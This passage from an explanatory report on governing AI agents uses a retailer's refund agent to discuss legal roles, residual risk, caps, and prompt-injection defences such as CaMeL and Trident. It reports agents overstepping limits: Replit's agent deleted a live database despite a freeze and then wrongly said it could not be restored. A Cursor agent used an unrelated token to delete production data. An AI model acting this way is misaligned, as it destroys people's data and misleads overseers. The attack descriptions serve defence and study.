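An inventory also helps a company work out its legal role, which can differ from one system to the next. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

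One company can be both a provider and a deployer. If a retailer builds a refund agent on a vendor's model and runs it under its own name, the vendor is the provider of the model, but the retailer probably counts as both the provider and the deployer of the agent. If the retailer bought a finished refund agent instead, it would normally be only the deployer. The Act can apply to a British retailer that serves customers in the EU.

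The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers have to manage risks, document the system, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to check input data and keep logs only to the extent that they control them. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it.

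Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley dates to 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* give the new dates. On 5 December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Rules | Provider's main duties | Deployer's main duties | Do they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
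| Banned practices | Do not supply banned systems | Do not use them | Yes, mostly since February 2025; a ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent began in December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Document the model and inform firms that build on it | None | Yes, since August 2025 for new models; older models have until August 2027 |
| Transparency | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | Disclose deepfakes and some published AI text | Yes, since August 2026; the extra time for marking content ended on 2 December |
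| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Manage risk, document, build in logging and oversight | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | As for stand-alone systems | As for stand-alone systems | From 2 August 2028 |

The Act does not list refund decisions as a high-risk use, so the 2027 date matters little for this agent. If the retailer is the agent's provider, it must already tell customers they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

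The vendor must also tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. The retailer can therefore get this information even if it has little bargaining power, although it will cover the model in general and not how it handles kettles.

FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that, despite the postponement, companies still have to list their AI systems, classify how they use them and assign owners. This advice comes from AscentAI, which has a commercial interest in compliance work, but a company can hardly tell which duties it has without taking those steps.

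### Do vendors hold the authority?

Frimpong argues that organisations remain accountable for AI while authority over it moves to vendors. The argument is conceptual, with no new data, but the events of 2026 offer some evidence for it.

Vendors have authority over the model and can use that authority in ways customers cannot see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. The company reversed the policy after researchers and developers objected, but customers could not have written a sensible test plan for a restriction they didn't know about.

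Customers kept authority over other parts of the system. Fable 5 was off by default for businesses using Copilot, and an administrator had to switch it on. Switching it on meant accepting that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. The administrator could not change that condition, but could refuse it and use a different model.

Suppliers share accountability with the firm that uses the AI system. The AI Act already places duties on model providers, and Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should recognise each supplier's part in creating a risk while keeping the firm primarily responsible.

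Frimpong's claim is therefore most convincing for a firm that buys a finished product with few settings, and least convincing for one that runs an open-weight model. How well it applies to a firm in the retailer's position depends partly on the firm's own choices. If the firm uses a moving model name, accepts the vendor's automatic fallback and keeps no inventory, it gives the vendor authority it could have retained.

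## How much uncontrolled risk should an organisation accept?

Even a retailer that has negotiated with its vendor, restricted its refund agent's permissions and kept a good inventory of its AI systems still faces some risk. The agent will give refunds to some people who should get nothing, and it could give them to thousands, so somebody has to decide whether to run it anyway.

### Residual risk and risk appetite

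Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A safeguard can therefore reduce a risk by making the event less likely or less harmful.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has decided in advance to accept. (NIST uses "risk tolerance" for much the same idea.) The retailer's board might accept up to £30,000 a year in routine mistaken refunds, but no single incident costing more than £50,000. The board should set these limits before the agent starts work, because after six months of fast refunds and happy customers, managers will be tempted to call whatever risk the agent carries acceptable.

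An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity, for example by keeping the agent away from orders above £500. It can reduce the risk with safeguards. It can transfer some of the cost to an insurer or, by contract, to the vendor, although this doesn't help a customer who was wrongly denied a refund. Or it can accept the risk and bear the cost itself. Most organisations will combine these four options, accepting whatever risk remains after the first three.

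Refusing to accept any uncontrolled risk is rarely sensible. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources away from more serious risks.

### What the refund agent might cost

The usual way to compare risks is to calculate an expected loss:

expected loss = probability × loss

The result is the retailer's average yearly cost if the same year were repeated many times. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 0.5% of its 100,000 requests. That makes 500 mistakes at £40 each, or £20,000 a year.

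A rarer danger for the retailer is that fraudsters discover wording that makes the agent approve anything, and share it online. Without a limit on the total, the agent might pay out £5 million before anyone stops it. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is 0.02 × £5 million, or £100,000. That is five times the cost of the routine errors, even though in most years the retailer would lose nothing this way.

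Better filters might halve the probability, which would leave an expected loss of £50,000. Alternatively, the retailer could have its payment software stop all refunds once they reach £50,000 in a day, and make sure staff discover the problem within that day. The attack would be as likely as before but would cost at most £50,000, so the expected loss would fall to £1,000.

These figures all rest on the 2%, which is a guess. If the true chance is 20%, they change as follows:

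| Safeguard | Largest loss | Expected yearly loss if the chance is 2% | Expected yearly loss if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £5 million | £100,000 | £1 million |
| Filters that halve the chance | £5 million | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| £50,000 daily cap, detection within a day | £50,000 | £1,000 | £10,000 |

If the retailer guesses a probability of 2% when the truth is 20%, it underestimates its expected loss by £900,000 a year without the cap, but by only £9,000 with it. The cap therefore protects the retailer when it doesn't know the probability, while the filters do not.

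The daily cap of £50,000 is well above the average of about £11,000 a day that the agent would pay out over the year if it approved every request. In the week after Christmas, however, genuine refunds might reach the cap, and honest customers would have to wait. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices an attack quickly, because one that went on for a week could cost £350,000. The cap does not reduce routine errors, which at £20,000 a year are now the larger expense.

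Whether £20,000 is too much depends on the alternative. NIST points out that an organisation replacing human work with AI needs a human baseline for comparison, and that this is hard to establish because people and AI systems do tasks differently. If the retailer's staff wrongly paid 0.4% of requests, their mistakes would cost it £16,000 a year. The agent's mistakes would cost only £4,000 more, and it would do the work of about nine people.

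### Where the formula fails

The retailer could not have learned the 2% from experience. By the arithmetic used earlier for test messages, ten years without a mass payout would still be consistent with a yearly chance of about 26%. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 2%, the retailer would need almost 150 such years. It could pool its records with other retailers, but if their agents run on the same model, one weakness might affect them all at the same time.

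According to NIST, being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. But a risk without a figure is easy to leave out of a calculation, which amounts to treating it as zero.

The formula also fails when a loss would be ruinous. The retailer's expected loss from a mass payout is £100,000 a year, but in any given year it will pay either nothing or £5 million. If it has £3 million in reserves, a single attack could close the business before its losses average out. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 18%. A much larger retailer could reasonably accept the same odds and the same expected loss.

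Money cannot repair some losses, such as the harm done if the agent revealed a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The retailer could put a price on such an event and multiply it by a probability, but the board would learn very little from the result.

Finally, the calculation counts only the retailer's money. Suppose the 500 routine errors were wrongful refusals instead of wrongful payments. The retailer would gain £20,000 and its customers would lose the same amount, but the calculation would include only the gain. NIST notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, and that the people harmed are not always users. Including their losses makes the calculation more complete, but it does not mean that they agreed to the risk.

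It is unsettled who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) asks which unknowns a system's operator may accept and which should involve executives, regulators or the people affected. One of the paper's examples is an AI-assisted update to an automated insulin pump. The manufacturer may know most about the software, but patients bear the physical risk of an unexpected effect.

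### Deciding without a probability

An organisation that doesn't know how likely harm is can still consider how bad the worst case would be. For an agent that acts on text from outsiders, David C advises assuming that an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools. The organisation can then use that worst case to apply David C's test of whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

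With the cap in place, someone who took over the refund agent could steal £50,000 a day, which the retailer could survive. An agent that could also change suppliers' bank details might send a £2 million payment to a stranger. The retailer could remove the tool for changing bank details and let the agent keep handling refunds.

Sometimes an organisation should refuse to deploy a system, or withdraw it. NIST says development and deployment should stop safely when the risk is unacceptable, and resume only once the organisation can manage it sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risk. This is unusually firm for NIST's framework, which otherwise lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

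Another rule is to start with uses that can be reversed. Dykstra argues that an organisation can safely automate some actions because they are minor, temporary or easy to undo, while others need prior review, a gradual rollout or a time limit. The retailer could first let its agent draft replies, then issue store credit that staff can cancel, and only then pay small cash refunds. Each stage would provide some evidence about the next, though imperfect evidence, since fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent once it pays cash.

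People have to decide in advance which actions belong in which group, because an agent could also misjudge whether a payment is reversible. Dykstra also recommends narrowing an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority weakens. After a model upgrade, for example, the retailer might lower the largest automatic refund from £50 to £20 until it has compared the new version's decisions with the old one's.

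How strict such rules should be is open to dispute. Guidehouse, a consultancy that advises banks, lists payments in *Beyond GenAI governance* among the actions that always need a person's explicit confirmation, however confident the agent is. Under that rule, someone at the retailer would have to approve every refund, so the agent would save much less work. The rule makes more sense for a large bank transfer than for a £40 refund, so the size of a loss should count as well as whether anyone can reverse it.

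Worst-case rules can also forbid too much. People can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any agent, and refusing to use an agent can hurt people, such as customers who wait a week for a refund because the staff are overwhelmed. Expected loss remains a reasonable guide to frequent, small and repairable errors. Worst-case rules are for losses that the organisation could not absorb or that the victim could not recover from.

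### What three frameworks count as acceptable

The EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework all allow for some remaining risk, but none gives a number for how much is acceptable.

| | EU AI Act, Article 9 | NIST framework | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law for providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary | Guidance for organisations that use agents |
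| Who sets the level | The provider first judges what is acceptable | The organisation, within any laws and industry rules | The organisation, according to its risk appetite |
| Main test | The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall | The risk must fit the organisation's tolerance | Impact and likelihood scores decide which risks need safeguards |
| If the risk is too high | The provider must take further measures | Stop until the risk is manageable | Add technical or other measures |

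The EU rule is the only one of the three with legal force. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add safeguards against risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't leave a fixable fault in its product and merely warn customers about it.

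The rule covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the retailer's own financial losses would not count even if refund agents were high-risk systems. It also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The law requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable".

The Act comes closest to setting a numerical limit on risk in its testing rules, which require providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. The maker of a system that screens job applicants, for example, would have to choose the mark the system must reach in testing before seeing the results, which makes it harder to declare a disappointing score good enough. The provider still chooses the mark, although it must suit the system's purpose.

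Khoo and colleagues, who developed Singapore's framework, recommend a more detailed procedure. An organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It then sets a minimum score for impact and another for likelihood, and a risk that reaches both needs safeguards. In one example, a company assesses an agent that researches topics online, with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it needs safeguards. Only 10 of the 38 risks that could apply to the agent reach both minimums.

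A second, more cautious company sets both minimums at 3 for an agent that writes and launches web applications, which leaves 25 of 48 risks on its list. The examples show how risk appetite can change the amount of work a company must do, but they are invented, so they cannot show whether the companies kept the right risks.

Requiring a minimum likelihood has a serious drawback because it can exclude high-impact risks. The retailer might score a mass payout 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood. Either company's minimums would then remove the risk from the list before anyone had considered a cap, the most valuable safeguard in the earlier calculation. Likelihood is also the score the retailer knows least about. A simple correction would be to keep every risk with an impact of 5 on the list, whatever its likelihood.

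Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to reassess the risk that remains after safeguards. They expect it to be significant for agents, partly because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and partly because an agent's abilities can combine in dangerous ways. This reassessment would be most useful if it included the risks that the first step removed.

### The gap in US banking guidance

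Banks have long had to decide how far to trust imperfect models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), says the new guidance should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

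The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is attached to the letter, does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) or AI agents, both of which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Another of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), repeats the exclusion in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

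A large bank therefore has federal guidance for the statistical model that scores a loan application, but this guidance does not cover an agent that reads the applicant's documents. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC says regulators also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

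Some of the principles would still be useful for agents. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess risks together as well as individually, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. If the retailer gave each of its three agents a separate daily cap of £50,000, one attack on all three could cost it up to £150,000 in a day.

The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before it has finished checking it if the need is urgent. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The Federal Reserve says material risk can remain even after rigorous checks.

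### An attempt to quantify the risk of agents

A board might hope for a better number than the retailer's guess. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a method that follows a failure as it spreads through a system and gives the whole path a score:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, R is how exposed the system is to it, and E is how easy the weakness is to exploit. S is the severity of the final consequence, and A is how much the damage spreads. K measures the safeguards as the chance of catastrophe without them divided by the chance with them, so a K of 2 means the safeguards halve the chance.

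Karim and colleagues apply the formula to simulations of a warehouse robot that might hit something and a banking agent that processes loan documents. For the banking agent, K was 1.339, and the chance of catastrophe was 22.3% with safeguards and would have been about 30% without them. Each simulation starts with a failure, so these percentages are the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe, not the share of all banking agents that end in one. The final score was 966,412 for the banking agent and 2,563,283 for the robot.

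The scores have no unit, although they look like sums of money. Karim and colleagues say they are suitable for comparison and are not estimates of actual losses. Experts assigned the inputs instead of measuring them. When the simulation varied the uncertain inputs, one in 20 of the banking agent's scores exceeded about 2.3 million. Both simulations cover only 0.75 seconds. That may suit a robot that has to stop before a collision, but a faulty loan decision could go unnoticed for weeks.

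A board therefore cannot compare a score of 966,412 with a risk appetite in pounds to decide whether to go ahead. The method is more useful for choosing between safeguards. For the banking agent, weakening detection raised the score most, while weakening response or recovery had only a modest effect. A bank that trusted the inputs would spend any extra money on detection first. The retailer's simpler calculation also depends on guesses, but its result is in pounds, and any board member can see that the 2% is a guess and ask what happens if it is wrong.

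### Accepting a risk on the basis of a summary

Even a good calculation can mislead the people who approve it. Dykstra objects that an executive may accept a risk described in a summary, while the staff who run the system later see the same risk as a confusing event on a screen. An auditor may then have to work out whether the accepted risk was that of the system the company actually deployed.

Suppose the retailer's board approves the refund agent in March after reading that a mass payout could cost at most £50,000 a day. In June, a manager raises the cap to £200,000 for a summer sale and forgets to lower it afterwards. The risk register still lists £50,000, but the possible daily loss is now four times what the board formally accepted.

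Dykstra calls the alternative "accountable partial understanding". Nobody has to understand the whole system, but the organisation has to record what it knows, what it doesn't know and who is responsible. The paper sets six conditions, which the retailer could apply to its cap like this:

| Condition | What the retailer might record |
|---|---|
| Clear scope and assumptions | The cap covers only the refund agent, and assumes that staff check the daily total at weekends too |
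| Evidence that others can inspect | Payment records from a test in which an engineer tried to exceed the cap |
| Assigned responsibility | The head of customer service accepts the remaining risk |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tested what happens if hundreds of refunds arrive in the same second |
| Ability to act | The head of customer service can lower the cap or suspend refunds |
| Upkeep | The approval lapses if anyone changes the cap, the model or the payment software |

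Under the last condition, raising the cap in June would have cancelled the board's approval. Dykstra suggests testing whether such a rule works by deliberately making a change and measuring how long the organisation takes to recognise that its earlier evidence no longer applies. The evidence should also come from a source other than the agent. If an agent writes software, tests it and certifies it, the company has little evidence beyond the agent's own claims.

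Dykstra presents the proposal as a framework still to be developed and reports no trial in a working company. The average organisation in IBM's survey expected to have 1,661 agents. With six entries for each agent, it would have almost 10,000 entries to keep up to date. A company would probably have to keep full records only for its most serious risks, and even those records would omit any weakness that nobody had thought of.

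Dykstra warns that competition and fear of liability can encourage companies to record too few unknowns or to overstate their evidence. A note that nobody had tested the cap against hundreds of simultaneous refunds could embarrass the retailer in court, but it could also persuade the board to pay for the test before the agent goes live.

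## How can harm be limited when behaviour cannot be guaranteed?

An organisation that cannot prevent every wrong action by an AI system can still limit the damage. The retailer, for example, caps the total refunds it gives each day. The cap is a fixed safeguard, meaning that ordinary software enforces it whatever the AI model outputs. The retailer therefore knows the most it can pay out in refunds in a day without having to predict what customers will write or how the model will respond.

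### Minimum permissions

An agent can't misuse a tool or record that it can't reach, so security engineers try to give each program only the access its job requires. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) applies this to individual tasks by separating an agent's plan, or what it can do to finish a task, from its policy, or what it is allowed to do. While handling a complaint, the refund agent needs only that customer's order. If it can't open other customers' records, no message can trick it into revealing their addresses.

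David C recommends a rule for agents that read outside material. The rule, which came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a language model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger who emails it use its payment tools, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't have those tools either.

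Applied strictly, the rule would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds while it reads a customer's message, because customers can look up their own orders and request refunds but can't issue them. The agent could only submit a request, and the payment software would decide by fixed rules, such as whether the order exists and the returns period is still open. A practical test for any action is whether the retailer would put a button for it on its website for any customer to press.

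David C also advises buyers to be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Giving an AI agent only the permissions its job requires does not prevent it from misusing them. For example, an agent that can issue refunds for broken kettles can also refund a kettle that works.

### Caps and rate limits

A cap limits the size of an action, and a rate limit limits how often it happens. If the payment software allows at most £50 per refund and 100 refunds an hour, the agent can pay out no more than £5,000 an hour. An attack that staff stop within two hours would cost at most £10,000.

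These limits work well against sudden, large failures but poorly against slow ones. An agent that wrongly paid one £40 refund an hour would never reach either limit, but would cost the retailer £80,000 over a year of 250 eight-hour days. The retailer also cannot cap harm it cannot quantify, such as an insulting reply to a bereaved customer.

### Designs that contain prompt injection

Some researchers have redesigned agents so that outside text has less influence on their actions. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the outside text but can't act. Software then blocks any action that uses untrusted data in a way the rules forbid.

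For a refund request, the program might look up the order, check whether the message reports a broken item, and if so refund the card used for the purchase. Hidden text in the message could make that check give the wrong result, but it couldn't add a step that sends money to a stranger, because the first model finishes writing the program before either model reads the message.

CaMeL works poorly when the message has to determine the steps, as when one customer wants a refund and another wants a replacement sent to a new address. *Trident* (2026) presents a system that lets outside text influence the plan, but only by a measured amount. The system uses three language models: a planner that never receives the raw text, a data model that reads the text but has no permissions, and a policy model that writes rules from trusted information. Ordinary software called a reference monitor checks everything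 the three models produce.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay what is owed. An attacker has added a line saying the caterer's bank details have changed.

1. Before any model reads the email, the policy model selects a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file.
2. The planner asks the data model whether the email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers sent it.
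3. The planner looks up that supplier in the company's records, and the monitor takes the account number from there.
4. The monitor allows the payment if the amount on the invoice is within the cap.
5. If the planner proposes paying the attacker's account instead, the monitor refuses.

The planner learns very little from the email. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together they allow only six combinations, however much text the attacker writes. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for such answers and σ bits for feedback, such as whether an action failed. *Trident* proves that, with everything else held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most this many courses of action:

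2^(β + σ)

If both budgets are zero, the outside text cannot change the agent's course. The proof holds even if all three models misbehave, but it assumes that the monitor works and that the administrator has correctly identified which sources to trust.

The limit is loose in practice. The median run on the harder set of test tasks used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even the lowest figures total 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million courses of action. The budgets never stopped anything in the main tests, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

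The table shows results with the model GPT-4.1. The standard tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, and the harder ones from a new benchmark in which nearly every plan depends on outside text.

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks completed without an attack | 82.5% | 42.3% | 68.0% |
| Successful attacks on standard tasks | 34.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
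| Harder tasks completed under attack | 20.2% | 9.8% | 54.2% |
| Successful attacks on harder tasks | 68.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Cost per standard task | $0.012 | $0.034 | $0.119 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many standard tasks as an undefended agent. Trident kept more of the agent's usefulness at ten times the cost. For the retailer's 100,000 decisions a year, that would mean about $11,900 instead of $1,200, though preventing one fraud could cover the expense. Trident's attack rates assume the user approves every request. No attack in the table succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. But Trident asked for approval about once in every two standard tasks under attack. At that rate, 400 refund requests a day would mean roughly 200 interruptions.

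The team that built Trident also designed the harder benchmark around tasks that CaMeL cannot plan in advance, which favours Trident in one respect of the comparison. They avoided the newest models, which developers train to resist such attacks. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they used, resisted every attack on the standard tasks without any defence, though 12.9% of attacks on the harder tasks succeeded.

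Results also vary with who runs the test. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reported that their system FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. FIDES labels data by how far its source can be trusted. With its rules enforced, it completed up to 16% more tasks than a basic agent. In the tests for *Trident*, however, FIDES completed 25.8% of the standard tasks with GPT-4.1 when it could not ask for approval. The tests used different models, which may explain part of the gap.

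Task completion may be too narrow a measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that this measure reflects the drawbacks of fixed defences but not their benefits, and proposes also measuring how much an agent can do without human help.

None of these designs can detect whether a customer is lying. If someone reports that a working kettle is broken, Trident passes the false answer to the planner, and the refund goes through.

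### Separating test and live systems

Staff can safely watch an agent make mistakes in a test system if it has no way to reach the live one. In July 2025, Replit, whose coding agent builds software from written requests, did not keep the two apart. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent without realising that the app's test and live versions shared one database.

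Lemkin declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In posts quoted by The Stack, he said the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically, and that its backups could be restored with one click. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and started work on a mode for planning without changing code. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now uses the production database while the editor uses the development one.

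The separate database is the most important change, because it protects live data even when an agent ignores its instructions. The planning mode lets a customer discuss the app safely during a freeze, but SaaStr doubts it enforces the freeze.

Testing in a separate system does not reveal faults that appear only with real customers and real data. The separation also fails if an agent in the test system finds a key to the live one, as happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

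### Backups and reversal

In April 2026 PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a test environment. When the agent had a problem with login details, it searched for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database at Railway, its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent's instructions prohibited unrequested destructive actions, but Crane describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing".

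PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS's token allowed far more than the job needed.

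Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command had no such window. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window would apply to both. This safeguard works whatever the reason for the deletion, but only if someone notices within two days. A similar delay would not help with data that an agent has already leaked.

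A backup is safest where the agent has no permission to access it. Staff also need to practise restoring it without asking the agent whether that is possible, since Lemkin nearly gave up on data that still existed after the agent wrongly told him it could not be restored.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. If the retailer sends 1% of its requests to a new version of its agent, that version will handle four a day. If the new version has a fault that affects one request in 100, the retailer would need about 300 requests, or 75 working days, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 10% of requests, it would need about eight working days.

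A staged release catches common faults with little harm, but it can miss rare faults and those that appear only under conditions that do not arise during the early stages. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after its staged release missed a fault of the second kind in ordinary software.

### Knight Capital and the price of a slow stop

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, traces Knight's loss to a faulty software update. Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. From 27 July 2012, staff installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work.

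The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had turned the old function on. Deploying the code in stages did not reveal the problem, because the trading programme that needed the new code did not start until 1 August.

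When the market opened that day, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

Knight had several of the right safeguards in a form that did not work:

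| Safeguard | What Knight had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Anyone whose job was to read them |
| Cap | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Software that stopped trading at the limit |
| Monitoring | A screen on which senior staff saw the positions growing | Automatic alerts, or a display of the limits |
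| Shutdown | Technicians working on the fault | Guidance on when to disconnect the system |
| Reversal | The ability to remove the new code | Knowledge that the old code was the problem |

Technicians tried to reverse the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout.

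The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty. Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

The daily cap is one way for the retailer to limit harm, provided that reaching it also alerts a staff member whose job is to respond. Anyone authorised to order a stop manually should be able to do so before finding the cause. A stop cannot recover money already lost, and if false alarms are frequent, someone will probably raise the cap or switch it off.

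Logs help staff work out which payments to reverse. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, its outputs and every tool call, and watching for failed attempts, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed. But logs prevent harm only once someone acts on them, which can take a long time even at a leading AI company. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it classed as "critical" until months after they happened.

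### Rehearsing the response

A written procedure might have told Knight's technicians to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. A rehearsal shows whether people can follow the procedure under pressure. On a quiet morning, the retailer could make a test copy of the agent approve every request and measure how long staff take to stop it. The staff would then have to list the affected payments, cancel those still pending and handle new requests themselves. The exercise might reveal that the only person who knows how to suspend refunds is on holiday.

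Rehearsals can cause failures too. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. A company that rehearses only its last incident has the same weakness, so the retailer should also practise for failures it has never had.

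### Do built-in controls reduce incidents?

Organisations in IBM's survey reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents a year. An incident was any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, so the count may include many trivial mistakes. Respondents rated 17% as highly severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain, which is about nine a year per organisation. Of these severe incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread to other systems.

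IBM also found that organisations that build controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, while those relying on manual governance faced more risk as they used more AI. The controls plausibly helped, since a payment cap works at any hour and at any volume. But the survey compares different organisations at one point in time, and they also differ in ways other than their controls.

Organisations with built-in controls also had 18% higher operating margins and used 16 times as many agents. They may be richer and better run, with more skilled engineers who would have had fewer incidents even without the controls. Having fewer emergencies may also give companies more time to build controls.

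The difference in the number of agents also casts doubt on the comparison. If the 25% refers to total incidents, an organisation with 16 times as many agents would have about 95% fewer incidents per agent. A gap that large suggests that the two groups use agents for different work, perhaps with many simple agents in one and a few risky ones in the other. Reporting could distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because a company with good logs will notice incidents that others miss, so the real benefit of controls could be larger than 25%.

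An experiment would give better evidence. The retailer could randomly assign half its refund requests to a process with an extra fixed check, such as matching each claim against the delivery record, and handle the other half as it does now. After a few months, staff could audit a sample from each half and compare the share of wrong payments.

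## Does human review restore control?

A payment cap limits the loss from a wrong refund, but it doesn't help determine whether the kettle was broken. Many organisations therefore rely on human review, in which a person checks an AI system's individual outputs or actions before or after they take effect. Review gives the retailer control over a refund only if the reviewer notices that the decision is wrong and can still change it. In recent experiments, reviewers often failed to notice wrong decisions.

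### Before, during and after

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

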